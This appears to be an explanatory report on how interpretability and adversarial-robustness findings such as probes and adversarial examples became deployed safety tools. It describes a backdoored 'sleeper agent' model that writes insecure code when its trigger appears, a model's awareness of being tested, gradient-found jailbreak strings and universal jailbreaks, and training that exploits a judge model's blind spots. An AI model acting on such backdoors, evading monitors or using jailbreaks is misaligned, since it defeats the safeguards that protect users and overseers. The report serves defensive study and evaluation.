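# How long exploratory machine-learning findings took to become usable safety tools

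## What counts as a finding, a safety tool and a lag?

Several methods that AI companies now use to prevent their systems from doing harm began as attempts to understand how those systems work. An exploratory finding is a result from research meant to understand how models behave, with no particular safety use planned. A safety tool is a method that developers or evaluators use to detect, prevent or measure harmful behaviour in a real system. The lag is the time between the first report of a finding and a stated milestone in its use. Five findings from 2013 to 2023 are documented well enough to measure their lags: adversarial examples, saliency maps, probes, influence functions and activation steering. All five concern neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image generators.

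### Networks, gradients and activations

A neural network consists of layers of small calculating units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before it and passes on a new number. Every connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter, and the weights together determine what the network does with a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image model, in which the first layers detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns such as faces. Language models do the same kind of thing with text, which they process as tokens (words or parts of words).

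The edge detectors emerge from training and are not written by a programmer. During training, the network receives an example, such as a photograph labeled "panda", and produces an answer. The training algorithm measures how wrong the answer is and shifts the weights a little to reduce the error, then repeats this batch by batch through millions or billions of examples. To find which way to shift each weight, the algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error changes as the weights change. If raising a weight slightly would raise the error, the algorithm lowers that weight. A procedure called backpropagation computes all these rates in one sweep from the last layer back to the first, which makes training practical even for very large networks.

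The same calculation can be applied to the input instead of the weights. A researcher can hold the weights fixed and compute how the output would change if each pixel changed. Two of the five findings came from doing roughly that.

Activations are the numbers that a model's units compute on the way from input to output. Unlike the weights, which stay the same once training ends, activations differ with every input, so researchers can study them to find out what a model is doing with a particular request. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes them as rich in information about a model's computations but opaque to a human reader as lists of raw numbers.

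### The five findings

Adversarial examples and saliency maps both entered deep learning in December 2013. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest such change to a photograph. They found changes that a person can hardly see but that made a well-known image classifier label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

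A saliency map is a picture or score that shows which parts of an input a model's output appears to depend on. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made one by computing how much a small change to each pixel of a photograph would change the model's score for a given kind of object.

Probes and activation steering work on activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether some property is present, for example whether a user's request is harmful. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers at many points inside a network, because probes measure the network without changing it.

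Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to a model's activations. Before the change, the model completed "I hate you because" with an insult. Afterwards, it completed the phrase with a declaration of love.

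An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had more or less weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) used it to trace a prediction to the training examples most responsible for it, without retraining the model once for each example.

Some of these findings were more exploratory than others. Szegedy and colleagues reported a counter-intuitive property of networks, and Alain and Bengio wanted better intuition about layers and a way to diagnose faulty models. Koh and Liang had practical uses in mind, such as finding errors in datasets, though not specifically safety uses. Activation steering is the hardest to classify. Turner and colleagues mainly wanted to draw out abilities that prompting misses, but their paper, at least in the later version that includes models from 2024, also reports that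 steering lowered the toxicity score of one model's text from 0.134 to 0.112. A short lag for steering would therefore partly reflect the safety-related result already in the paper.

None of the five has a clear starting date either. Koh and Liang credit the mathematics of influence functions to a 1980 work by the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, and counting from then can add 37 years to the lag. Simonyan and colleagues note that others had applied a similar technique to a different type of classifier by 2010. Turner and colleagues list several precursors, including 2016 work that pushed an image generator's internal numbers in the direction of a smile and a 2022 method that searched for steering vectors one at a time. For adversarial examples, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first observation,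 but Alain and Bengio cite another 2013 paper, by Biggio and colleagues, alongside Szegedy's as work on fooling networks.

A workable convention is to measure each lag from the paper that brought the technique to deep neural networks in the form later researchers adopted. The starting years are then 2013, 2013, 2016, 2017 and 2023. This convention gives shorter lags than a historian of statistics would, especially for influence functions.

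### Five milestones

The end of a lag must be defined as carefully as its start. People say a technique "works" to mean anything from a successful demonstration to a permanent place in a company's procedures, and the two can be years apart. This report uses five milestones to distinguish these meanings. The right-hand column gives the dates for probes.

| Milestone | What has to have happened | Probes |
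|---|---|---|
| First report | Someone publishes the finding | October 2016 |
| Working method | Other people can apply it to models of practical size, at a bearable cost | October 2016 |
| Useful in a controlled test | It succeeds at a safety task, against simpler methods, where the testers know the right answers | 2024 |
| Used on a real system | Developers or evaluators apply it to a model that people use or soon will | January 2026 |
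| Routine use | It is a standing part of how an organisation works | October 2026 |

Each milestone requires something that the previous one does not guarantee. Influence functions are an example of a long gap between a first report and a working method. The textbook formula requires inverting a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter, and the work grows with the cube of the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, that means about a billion billion operations. The formula was sound for decades before anyone could use it on such a network, and much of Koh and Liang's contribution was an approximation that needs less computation.

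There was no such gap for probes. Alain and Bengio introduced probes and fitted them to Inception v3 and ResNet-50, two popular image classifiers at the time, in the same paper. The delay came from finding a safety task that probes could do.

In 2024 the AI company Anthropic tested simple probes on "sleeper agents", language models that its researchers had given a hidden backdoor. The models wrote sound code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it indicated 2024. The probes separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation 100%. The lag, measured to this test, is about eight years. Anthropic doubted how widely the result would apply, because inserting the backdoor may have made the signal unusually easy to find, and a model that became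 deceptive during ordinary training might not show a similar one.

A test of that kind also doesn't show whether a probe is worth using when a company could pay a second language model to check every conversation. The second model is the baseline, the simpler or more established method that a new one must beat. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that the best probes performed about as well as the language-model checkers at a small fraction of the cost. A strict reader could therefore date the controlled-test milestone later than 2024.

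The same paper announced that probes were running in the public versions of Gemini. From October 2016 to January 2026 is nine years and three months, or roughly ten years if we subtract only the calendar years. Use began somewhat before the announcement, and companies seldom publish the day they turn on a safeguard, so dates for this milestone tend to be late. Part of the delay between laboratory and product was technical, because probes trained only on short prompts did poorly on very long ones. Researchers call this kind of difference between training data and the data a method is used on a distribution shift, and a controlled test can easily miss it.

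Routine use depends mostly on an organisation deciding how sensitive the alarm should be and who responds when it sounds, and continuing to pay for it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, which puts this milestone ten years after the first report. Adoption is weak evidence that a method works well, though. *Technical primer* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

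So probes took zero, eight, nine or ten years, depending on the milestone. Studies of how long medical discoveries take to reach patients run into the same difficulty. Comparing the lags of different findings is meaningful only if they are measured to the same milestone. If a finding has not yet reached that milestone, we know only its minimum lag. For example, if a technique from December 2013 is still not in routine use in December 2026, its lag to routine use is at least thirteen years, and it may never get there.

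### Three kinds of use

The word "use" is also confusing. A technique can help people do research, help them decide whether to release a model, or protect a system that is already running. These uses have different standards, so a technique that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

Usefulness for research is the easiest standard to meet. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) argued that without a clear understanding of how networks function, building better ones comes down to trial and error, and they proposed using pictures of a network's inner workings to gain that understanding. Alain and Bengio told researchers who found probe measurements helpful not to worry too much about whether the probes were optimal. That is sensible advice for someone planning another experiment, since a misleading measurement wastes a few days. By this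 standard, most of the five findings were useful almost at once. But a method that has only improved research is not yet a safety tool, because nobody has used it to detect, prevent or measure harm in a real system.

A safety tool must meet a higher standard when it informs a release decision. Before a company releases a model, its staff or outside evaluators examine it for dangerous behaviour, and an error can lead the company to release a harmful model or withhold a sound one. Evaluators do have time, so they can apply a slow and expensive method to a few hundred suspicious cases and check the results another way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release used a system that translates activations into ordinary sentences. The system revealed evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in cases where the model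 had written nothing to that effect. The auditors then corroborated the findings with independent methods.

A method that protects a running system has to judge each conversation as it happens, among enormous numbers of harmless ones, while some users actively try to get round it. False alarms become the main constraint. A probe that caught every attack but also blocked one honest user in twenty would be useful for research but not as a safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's defences against attempts to trick Claude into giving dangerous help, compares probes with other classifiers only after setting each to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations.

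Claims about lags are misleading when they mix up these uses. A method that helped with a single pre-release audit has been used on a real system, but it does not protect live conversations. A method too slow to run on live traffic is still useful if auditors rely on it before every release.

### The practical question

The lag matters because many people in the field think powerful AI may arrive soon. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans on the assumption that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. By powerful AI they meant systems that match or exceed the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They acknowledged that some other approaches to safety might offer stronger guarantees, but thought it unclear whether those would be ready in time, so they prioritised measures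 that developers can quickly add to the way they already build models. The term "short timelines" refers to the view that AI able to do most research, or to cause a catastrophe, will arrive within about two to five years.

That view directly affects what research gets done. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, had moved away from its long-term programme of understanding networks completely. The team still does some basic science but now concentrates more on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

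Probes took more than nine years to go from a first report to a public product. At that pace, a finding reported this month would become a product in early 2036. If a finding takes a decade to become useful, and the deadline may come sooner, is exploratory work still worth funding?

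## What came of the work on adversarial examples since 2013?

People were deliberately fooling classifiers well before neural networks became good at recognising photographs. The first targets were spam filters. A simple filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of ordinary mail, and adds up the weights. Spammers misspelled spam-like words and added ordinary ones until the total fell below the filter's threshold, while keeping the message readable. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) identify a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues as the first academic study of such tricks, and complain that many later researchers date the subject from 2014.

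In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) extended the idea from linear filters to more complicated classifiers, including small neural networks. They attacked detectors of malicious PDF files and found them easy to evade. Removing material from a PDF tends to break it, so their hypothetical attacker could only add material, and chose what to add by gradient descent on the detector's suspicion score.

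Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what neural networks had learned, not to defend against attackers, when they reported the same weakness in large image classifiers in December 2013. In one comparison, they added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a network still got about half of them right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although those had changed far less. Many of the adversarial digits also fooled other networks, including networks trained on entirely different examples, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Counting from the spam papers rather than from 2013 would add nine years to each lag.

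### Why small changes work

Szegedy and colleagues needed a slow search to find each altered image, and they could only speculate about the cause. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a shortcut. The explanation was that networks behave in a nearly linear way, much like the old spam filters, and that a great many tiny changes add up. The shortcut, called the fast gradient sign method, is one line long:

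η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the error. The gradient of the error with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, has one number for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, and ε is the size of the change allowed. The attacker adds the result, η, to the image, which moves every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error.

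Three features are enough to see it work. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" whenever the score 2a − 3b + c is above zero, and an input has a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.3. The score is 0.7, so the answer is "cat", correctly. The error grows as the score falls, so the method lowers a and c, which have positive weights, and raises b, which has a negative one. With ε = 0.15:

| Feature | Weight | Before | After |
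|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| b | −3 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| c | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Score | | 0.7 (cat) | −0.2 (not cat) |

Of the eight ways to move three features each up or down by 0.15, only this one changes the answer. A random choice would usually miss it, but the gradient gives it immediately.

The score moved by 0.9, which is ε times the average size of a weight (2) times the number of features (3). A colour photograph fed to a network has about 150,000 pixel values instead of three. If the weights stayed the same size, changing each value by three millionths would move the score just as far. Real networks have smaller weights and are not exactly linear, but the trend is the same. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a leading image classifier with a change about as large as the smallest step a standard image file can record.

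The method needs only one gradient calculation per image, which made it practical to generate thousands of adversarial examples and train models on them.

### Two defences with some substance

Adversarial training means showing a network altered images with the correct labels during training, so that it learns to classify them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried a version before Goodfellow and colleagues used theirs to reduce a handwritten-digit network's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the attack in that test took a single step along the gradient, and an attack that takes many smaller steps, recalculating the direction each time, is more effective.

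Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea into a precise goal:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the error, δ is the change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example all those that move no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the worst permitted change, and the outer part represents the defender's search for weights that keep the error low even then. For each batch of images, the training program changes each image in several small steps that raise the error, bringing the total change back into S whenever it falls outside. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. Each of the inner steps needs its own gradient, so training takes several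 times as much computation as usual.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reported a network that kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, under the strongest attacks tried. Guessing would score 10%, and an undefended network under the same kind of attack scores close to zero. The paper said the findings suggested that "secure neural networks are within reach" and invited others to attack its models.

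Adversarial training cannot prove that a classifier will resist attack, because a better attack may succeed where earlier ones failed. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee, but it makes the classifier less sensitive to fine detail. The defender makes many copies of the incoming image, adds different random noise to each, has an ordinary network classify them all, and returns the most common answer. The random noise is much larger than the attacker's change and tends to drown it out.

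Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a change the vote can withstand:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

In the formula, σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and p₂ is the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is 0.64. No change smaller than R can alter the answer, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The proof covers every classifier that could have produced such a vote. The one most vulnerable to attack has a straight boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack, and even that one keeps its majority until the change reaches R. The defender can only estimate the vote by sampling, so the guarantee holds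 only with very high probability.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-sized photographs, this produced a classifier that was both correct and provably stable for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3, the figure was 12%. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change a single pixel completely, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. Stronger noise gives a larger radius but makes ordinary pictures harder to recognise. Accuracy without any attack fell from 67% at the noise setting used for the smaller radius to 44% at the setting used for the larger one.

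The guarantee also covers only the kind of change specified in the theorem, so it doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) makes the general objection that an attacker needs to find only one undefended route.

### Most other defences failed

Researchers proposed many defences in those years that needed less computation, and most of them failed when others re-tested them. An early re-examination by Carlini and Wagner found ways round ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine worked by spoiling the gradient that an attacker would follow, sometimes by accident. The adversarial examples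 still existed, but the standard attack failed to find them, and the defences' designers mistook that for safety. The paper's new attacks got round six of the seven completely and the other one partly. On their own, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack. The two defences that did not depend on spoiled gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Mądry's kept 47%.

After that, researchers knew they should test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of how the defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines thirteen more defences from the top conferences. Most of the defences' designers had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still defeated all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and they concluded that this kind of testing cannot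 be automated.

People who break defences choose their targets, so thirteen out of thirteen doesn't show how often defences fail in general. Seven out of nine is closer to a true failure rate, because Athalye and colleagues examined every defence the conference had accepted that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no proof.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who worked on all of these re-examinations, later told an audience of AI alignment researchers that the field had produced more than nine thousand papers in ten years, with very limited progress on the one problem they addressed. In the same talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he showed a recent defence from a top computer security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary images, but its accuracy rose to 100%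 on the images tested under the paper's own attack. This was a warning sign, because an attack should not make a classifier more accurate. When Carlini changed one character in the attack code, the accuracy fell to 5%.

He did not name the defence, but it was probably Sabre, which appeared at the same conference in 2024. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) analysed Sabre in more detail and traced its apparent robustness to a bug in the evaluation code. Fixing one line reduced accuracy under attack to zero. Three revisions of the defence followed, and changing one line or one minus sign was enough to break each of them.

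### The plateau on CIFAR-10

One bad paper proves little about a field, and Carlini accepted that critics should also look at the best work. RobustBench, a public leaderboard set up in 2020, makes that possible by running a fixed set of attacks, called AutoAttack, on every submitted model. It also accepts adaptive attacks. In his talk, Carlini showed that progress on CIFAR-10 had looked steady in 2020. A straight line through the early results would have reached about 90% by the time he spoke, but progress had levelled off.

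Later results support him. In early 2024 the record was about 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised it to 74% by working out the most efficient mix of model size, training data and computing power. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports a best result of 75.28% and counts 98 models in the CIFAR-10 ranking for changes of up to 8 steps per pixel value, none newer than 2024. The plateau has therefore continued, though the lack of new entries may be due as much to researchers moving on to language models as to the difficulty of the problem.

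Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that more computing power would raise the score slowly and that it would level off near 90%. They showed people the images that had fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because the attack had changed some images so that they no longer matched their original labels. The record is therefore about fifteen points below the estimated limit, rather than the twenty-five points that separate it from 100%. The team also judged that closing the gap by scale alone would be impractical.

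Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, and researchers who propose defences rarely report the loss. The top model in Bunzel's count classifies 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best undefended model classifies 99.5% correctly. The robust model therefore makes about thirteen times as many errors (6.4% against 0.5%). Some of the difference comes from the choice of network. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

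### Why companies mostly ignored it

Few companies would accept that many extra errors to stop an attack they had never seen. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), published seven years after the first report of adversarial examples, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that 25 had no suitable tools for securing their machine-learning systems. For *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector. They found simple tricks, such as altered company logos, where readers of the academic literature would have expected careful optimisation.

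The same was true of the companies with the most expertise. Carlini (2024), in *Making Adversarial ML Practical*, wrote that a decade of work had had "little practical impact", and that the largest models at the time used neither adversarial training nor randomized smoothing to defend against adversarial examples. He said this was largely because the attacks worked in academic settings but nobody considered them practical.

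Chatbots gave adversarial attacks an obvious use and many willing attackers for the first time. Companies train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and many users want to get around the refusals. Wording that does so is called a jailbreak, and writing one takes no mathematics. Jailbreaks can also be found using gradients. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) used them to find strings of text that made models comply. The strings carried over to models whose weights the researchers had never seen, much as Szegedy's altered digits had.

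### What carried over to language models

The first practice to carry over was attacking one's own system before someone else does. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that more than fifty outside experts had already tried to make the model misbehave. Developers of leading models now routinely do something similar. Research on adversarial examples is only partly responsible for this, because armies and computer security firms had practised "red teaming" for decades. The research contributed the rule, learned after dozens of published defences were broken, that a defence counts for little until someone who understands it has tried hard to break it.

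The second was training on attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a defence that Anthropic built around its Claude models. The team began with a written set of rules, the "constitution", that separated forbidden content, mainly help with chemical and biological weapons, from harmless content on related subjects. A language model then wrote many requests and answers of both kinds. The team had these reworded, translated and recast in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's request, and the other reads Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

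The procedure is a form of adversarial training in which a language model, rather than the gradient, is used to generate the attacks. The substitution matters because the inner step of Mądry's method tried to find the worst permitted change to an input, whereas a language model asked for jailbreaks produces plausible ones, and nobody can say how far those are from the worst.

Sharma and colleagues tested the system on 10,000 computer-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. People offered a cash reward had already spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that gets answers to a list of forbidden questions, but the prototype also refused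 too many harmless requests. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a newer version. Of the more than 300 people who took part, four got through all eight stages, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic began using classifiers of this type with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and limited their scope to the most dangerous weapons. The trade-off is much better than with the image defences. Adversarial training lowers an image classifier's accuracy by several points across all inputs, whereas these classifiers inconvenience fewer than one ordinary user in two hundred. Anthropic could also add them without retraining Claude. By January 2026 it had published a second generation, which relies partly on probes. Other groups have tried to build the defence into the model itself. Circuit breakers, for example, disrupt the activations that lead to harmful answers.

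It has become harder to tell how robust any of this is. Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the older problems were well defined. An image has a correct label, the permitted changes have a size limit, and accuracy on a test set clearly measures success, yet even these "toy" problems are largely unsolved. For a language model, nobody has a formula for deciding whether an answer would help someone build a bomb. In his FAR.AI talk, Carlini said he could judge a new image defence in two days, and that he didn't think anyone in the world could do the same for a language model. He allowed that text might be easier to defend, because a prompt gives an attacker far fewer options than an image with a million adjustable numbers. If it is, researchers could solve the problem without being able to confirm that they had.

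Adaptive attacks still defeat most published defences, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defence that is scalable, provable and robust in practice all at the same time.

### Is a partial defence worth having?

Carlini argued that alignment researchers have a harder problem than his and perhaps less time, so they should avoid any plan that requires solving adversarial examples. He considers attackers even where nobody expects one, because an attacker gives an estimate of the worst case. If someone trying to make a model deceive its users cannot do it, the model is unlikely to deceive them by chance.

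People who run real systems usually answer that a defence doesn't have to be perfect if it makes attacks difficult. This argument has some merit. The CIFAR-10 problem assumes an attacker who has the complete model and can change any pixel, and Carlini conceded that defending against such an attacker may have been too much to ask. The user of a hosted chatbot has neither the weights nor unlimited attempts, and the company can close the account. Spam is an encouraging precedent. When spammers began to hide their text inside images in 2005, the filter makers responded, the spammers distorted the images, and the filter makers responded again. Neither side won, but Biggio and Roli note that the volume of image spam went down.

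If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about sixteen tries, which would take an afternoon. This estimate is rough because an attacker who has failed ten times with one trick will probably fail the eleventh time too, and sixteen suspicious requests in a row may get noticed. One answer is rarely enough to make a weapon, so the attacker needs a method that works repeatedly, which is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found one for its Claude Mythos model. However, a jailbreak that the company described as potentially "narrow, non-universal" had just drawn a response from the US government.

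Making attacks harder helps much less in two other situations. First, if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the classifiers, so the classifiers add no difficulty. Second, the attacker may be a training process. Many plans for controlling advanced AI have one model judge another's work, and the second model learns whatever earns a good verdict. If the judge has blind spots, training will search for them through millions of attempts, and it can't be stopped by fatigue or by closing an account. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, warns that every current machine-learning system is open to adversarial attack, which is a serious problem for existing alignment proposals. Results on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard since then give no reason to withdraw the warning.

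Carlini seems right about guarantees and any safety plan that needs one, while the practitioners seem right about the narrower job of keeping human users of a hosted model away from a short list of dangerous subjects. A company finally adopted the work for that narrower job.

### The five dates

The dates of the milestones depend on what counts as the same line of work. Adversarial training for image classifiers held up when it was re-examined in 2018, but six years later it had no documented place in the largest models. Counted separately, it is an unfinished case, and its lag to routine use is already almost thirteen years. The classifiers that protect Claude use the same method but not the same models, and they passed their own controlled test only in January 2025, four months before they went into service. If the adversarial testing of GPT-4 counts as a descendant, the first use on a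 real system came in March 2023 or a little earlier, after about nine years. The table follows the main line, from altered photographs to classifiers trained on attacks.

| Milestone | Date | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | December 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples in deep networks | – |
| Working method | December 2014 | The fast gradient sign method makes them cheap to produce and to train on | 1 year |
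| Useful in a controlled test | February 2018 | Adversarial training holds up where seven other image defences fail | 4 years 2 months |
| Used on a real system | May 2025 | Anthropic's classifiers go into service with Claude Opus 4 | 11 years 5 months |
| Routine use | January 2026 | Anthropic publishes a second generation of the classifiers | 12 years 1 month |

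## How did probes become monitors for deployed models?

Alain and Bengio introduced probes in 2016 to learn what each layer of an image classifier contributes. The second generation of Anthropic's classifiers instead uses a probe to check every conversation, and runs a larger classifier only when something looks wrong.

"Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes" (Alain and Bengio, 2016) asks why later layers of a neural network make it much easier to name the object in a picture. Each layer receives only what the previous layer passes on, so it cannot add information about the picture. The paper attributes the improvement to a change in form, since information can be present but hard to use. As an example, it prints a photograph of a lion as raw bytes, which contain everything in the picture but don't let a person quickly recognize the lion. A network gradually makes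 the information easier to use, and a simple classifier attached to each layer can measure its progress.

### One weight per activation

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w has one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and b, and converts the total into a probability, p. With activations (0.5, −1, 2), weights (1, 0.5, 1.5) and b = −2, the total is 1 and p is 0.73. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for examples that have the property and low for the rest.

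Alain and Bengio used the many-class version of this formula on ResNet-50. A probe after the first block of layers misidentified the object 94% of the time. The error fell almost steadily from block to block and reached 31% at the last one, although the training procedure does not explicitly optimize the middle layers for use by a linear classifier.

A researcher can fit a probe to any label, including labels the network isn't trained to predict. Language researchers were doing this by 2016. Within two years they had found that probes could recover parts of speech and grammatical structure from language models' activations, often with accuracy well above 90%.

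### The dispute over what a probe measures

A probe has parameters of its own, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model encodes. Alain and Bengio found an early hint of this when they attached probes to a handwritten-digit network whose weights were still random. The error fell from 8% on the raw image to 2% after a few random layers, so a successful probe did not show that the network had learned anything.

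In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a measure of the problem called selectivity. Their probes' main task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model released in 2018. For the control task, they randomly assigned every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels, so that "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. Because these labels are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising which word goes with which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

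| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform about the same on real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have learned almost any labelling. The control can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which suggested that the first layer represents grammar better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0), so the first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes individual words easier to identify.

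The control also has a weakness, because its result depends on the language model and not only on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes an experiment in which accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) instead measured how compactly the labels can be described given the activations. By this measure, a probe that needs a complicated rule scores worse than one that reaches the same accuracy with a simple rule.

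The field has settled on the view, summarised in *Excess Separability* (2026), that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a stated control. A failed probe shows even less, only that a linear classifier could not find the property at the point in the model that was probed.

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. That matters more to a scientist who wants to explain the model's behaviour than to a company that wants an alarm, which only has to be right about new inputs. But a probe that has learned a shortcut, such as the vocabulary of its training examples, may fail when the inputs change. The scientists' worry about what a probe had learned later became a practical worry about distribution shift.

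### Looking for truth and deception

Safety researchers had a further problem with labels. If a model knows things that people do not, nobody can supply the correct answers for training a probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge without any labels. They wrote each question out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the model's activations for both versions. They then looked for a probe whose two probabilities, p₊ for "yes" and p₋ for "no", behaved as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should:

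loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. A pair of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while a pair of 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Other properties can behave the same way as truth. If each question comes with a character's opinion, then "this is the answer the character would give" is also right for exactly one version of each pair, and it gets just as low a loss. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the method can go wrong because it removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is the wording, and assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, when sometimes it is something else.

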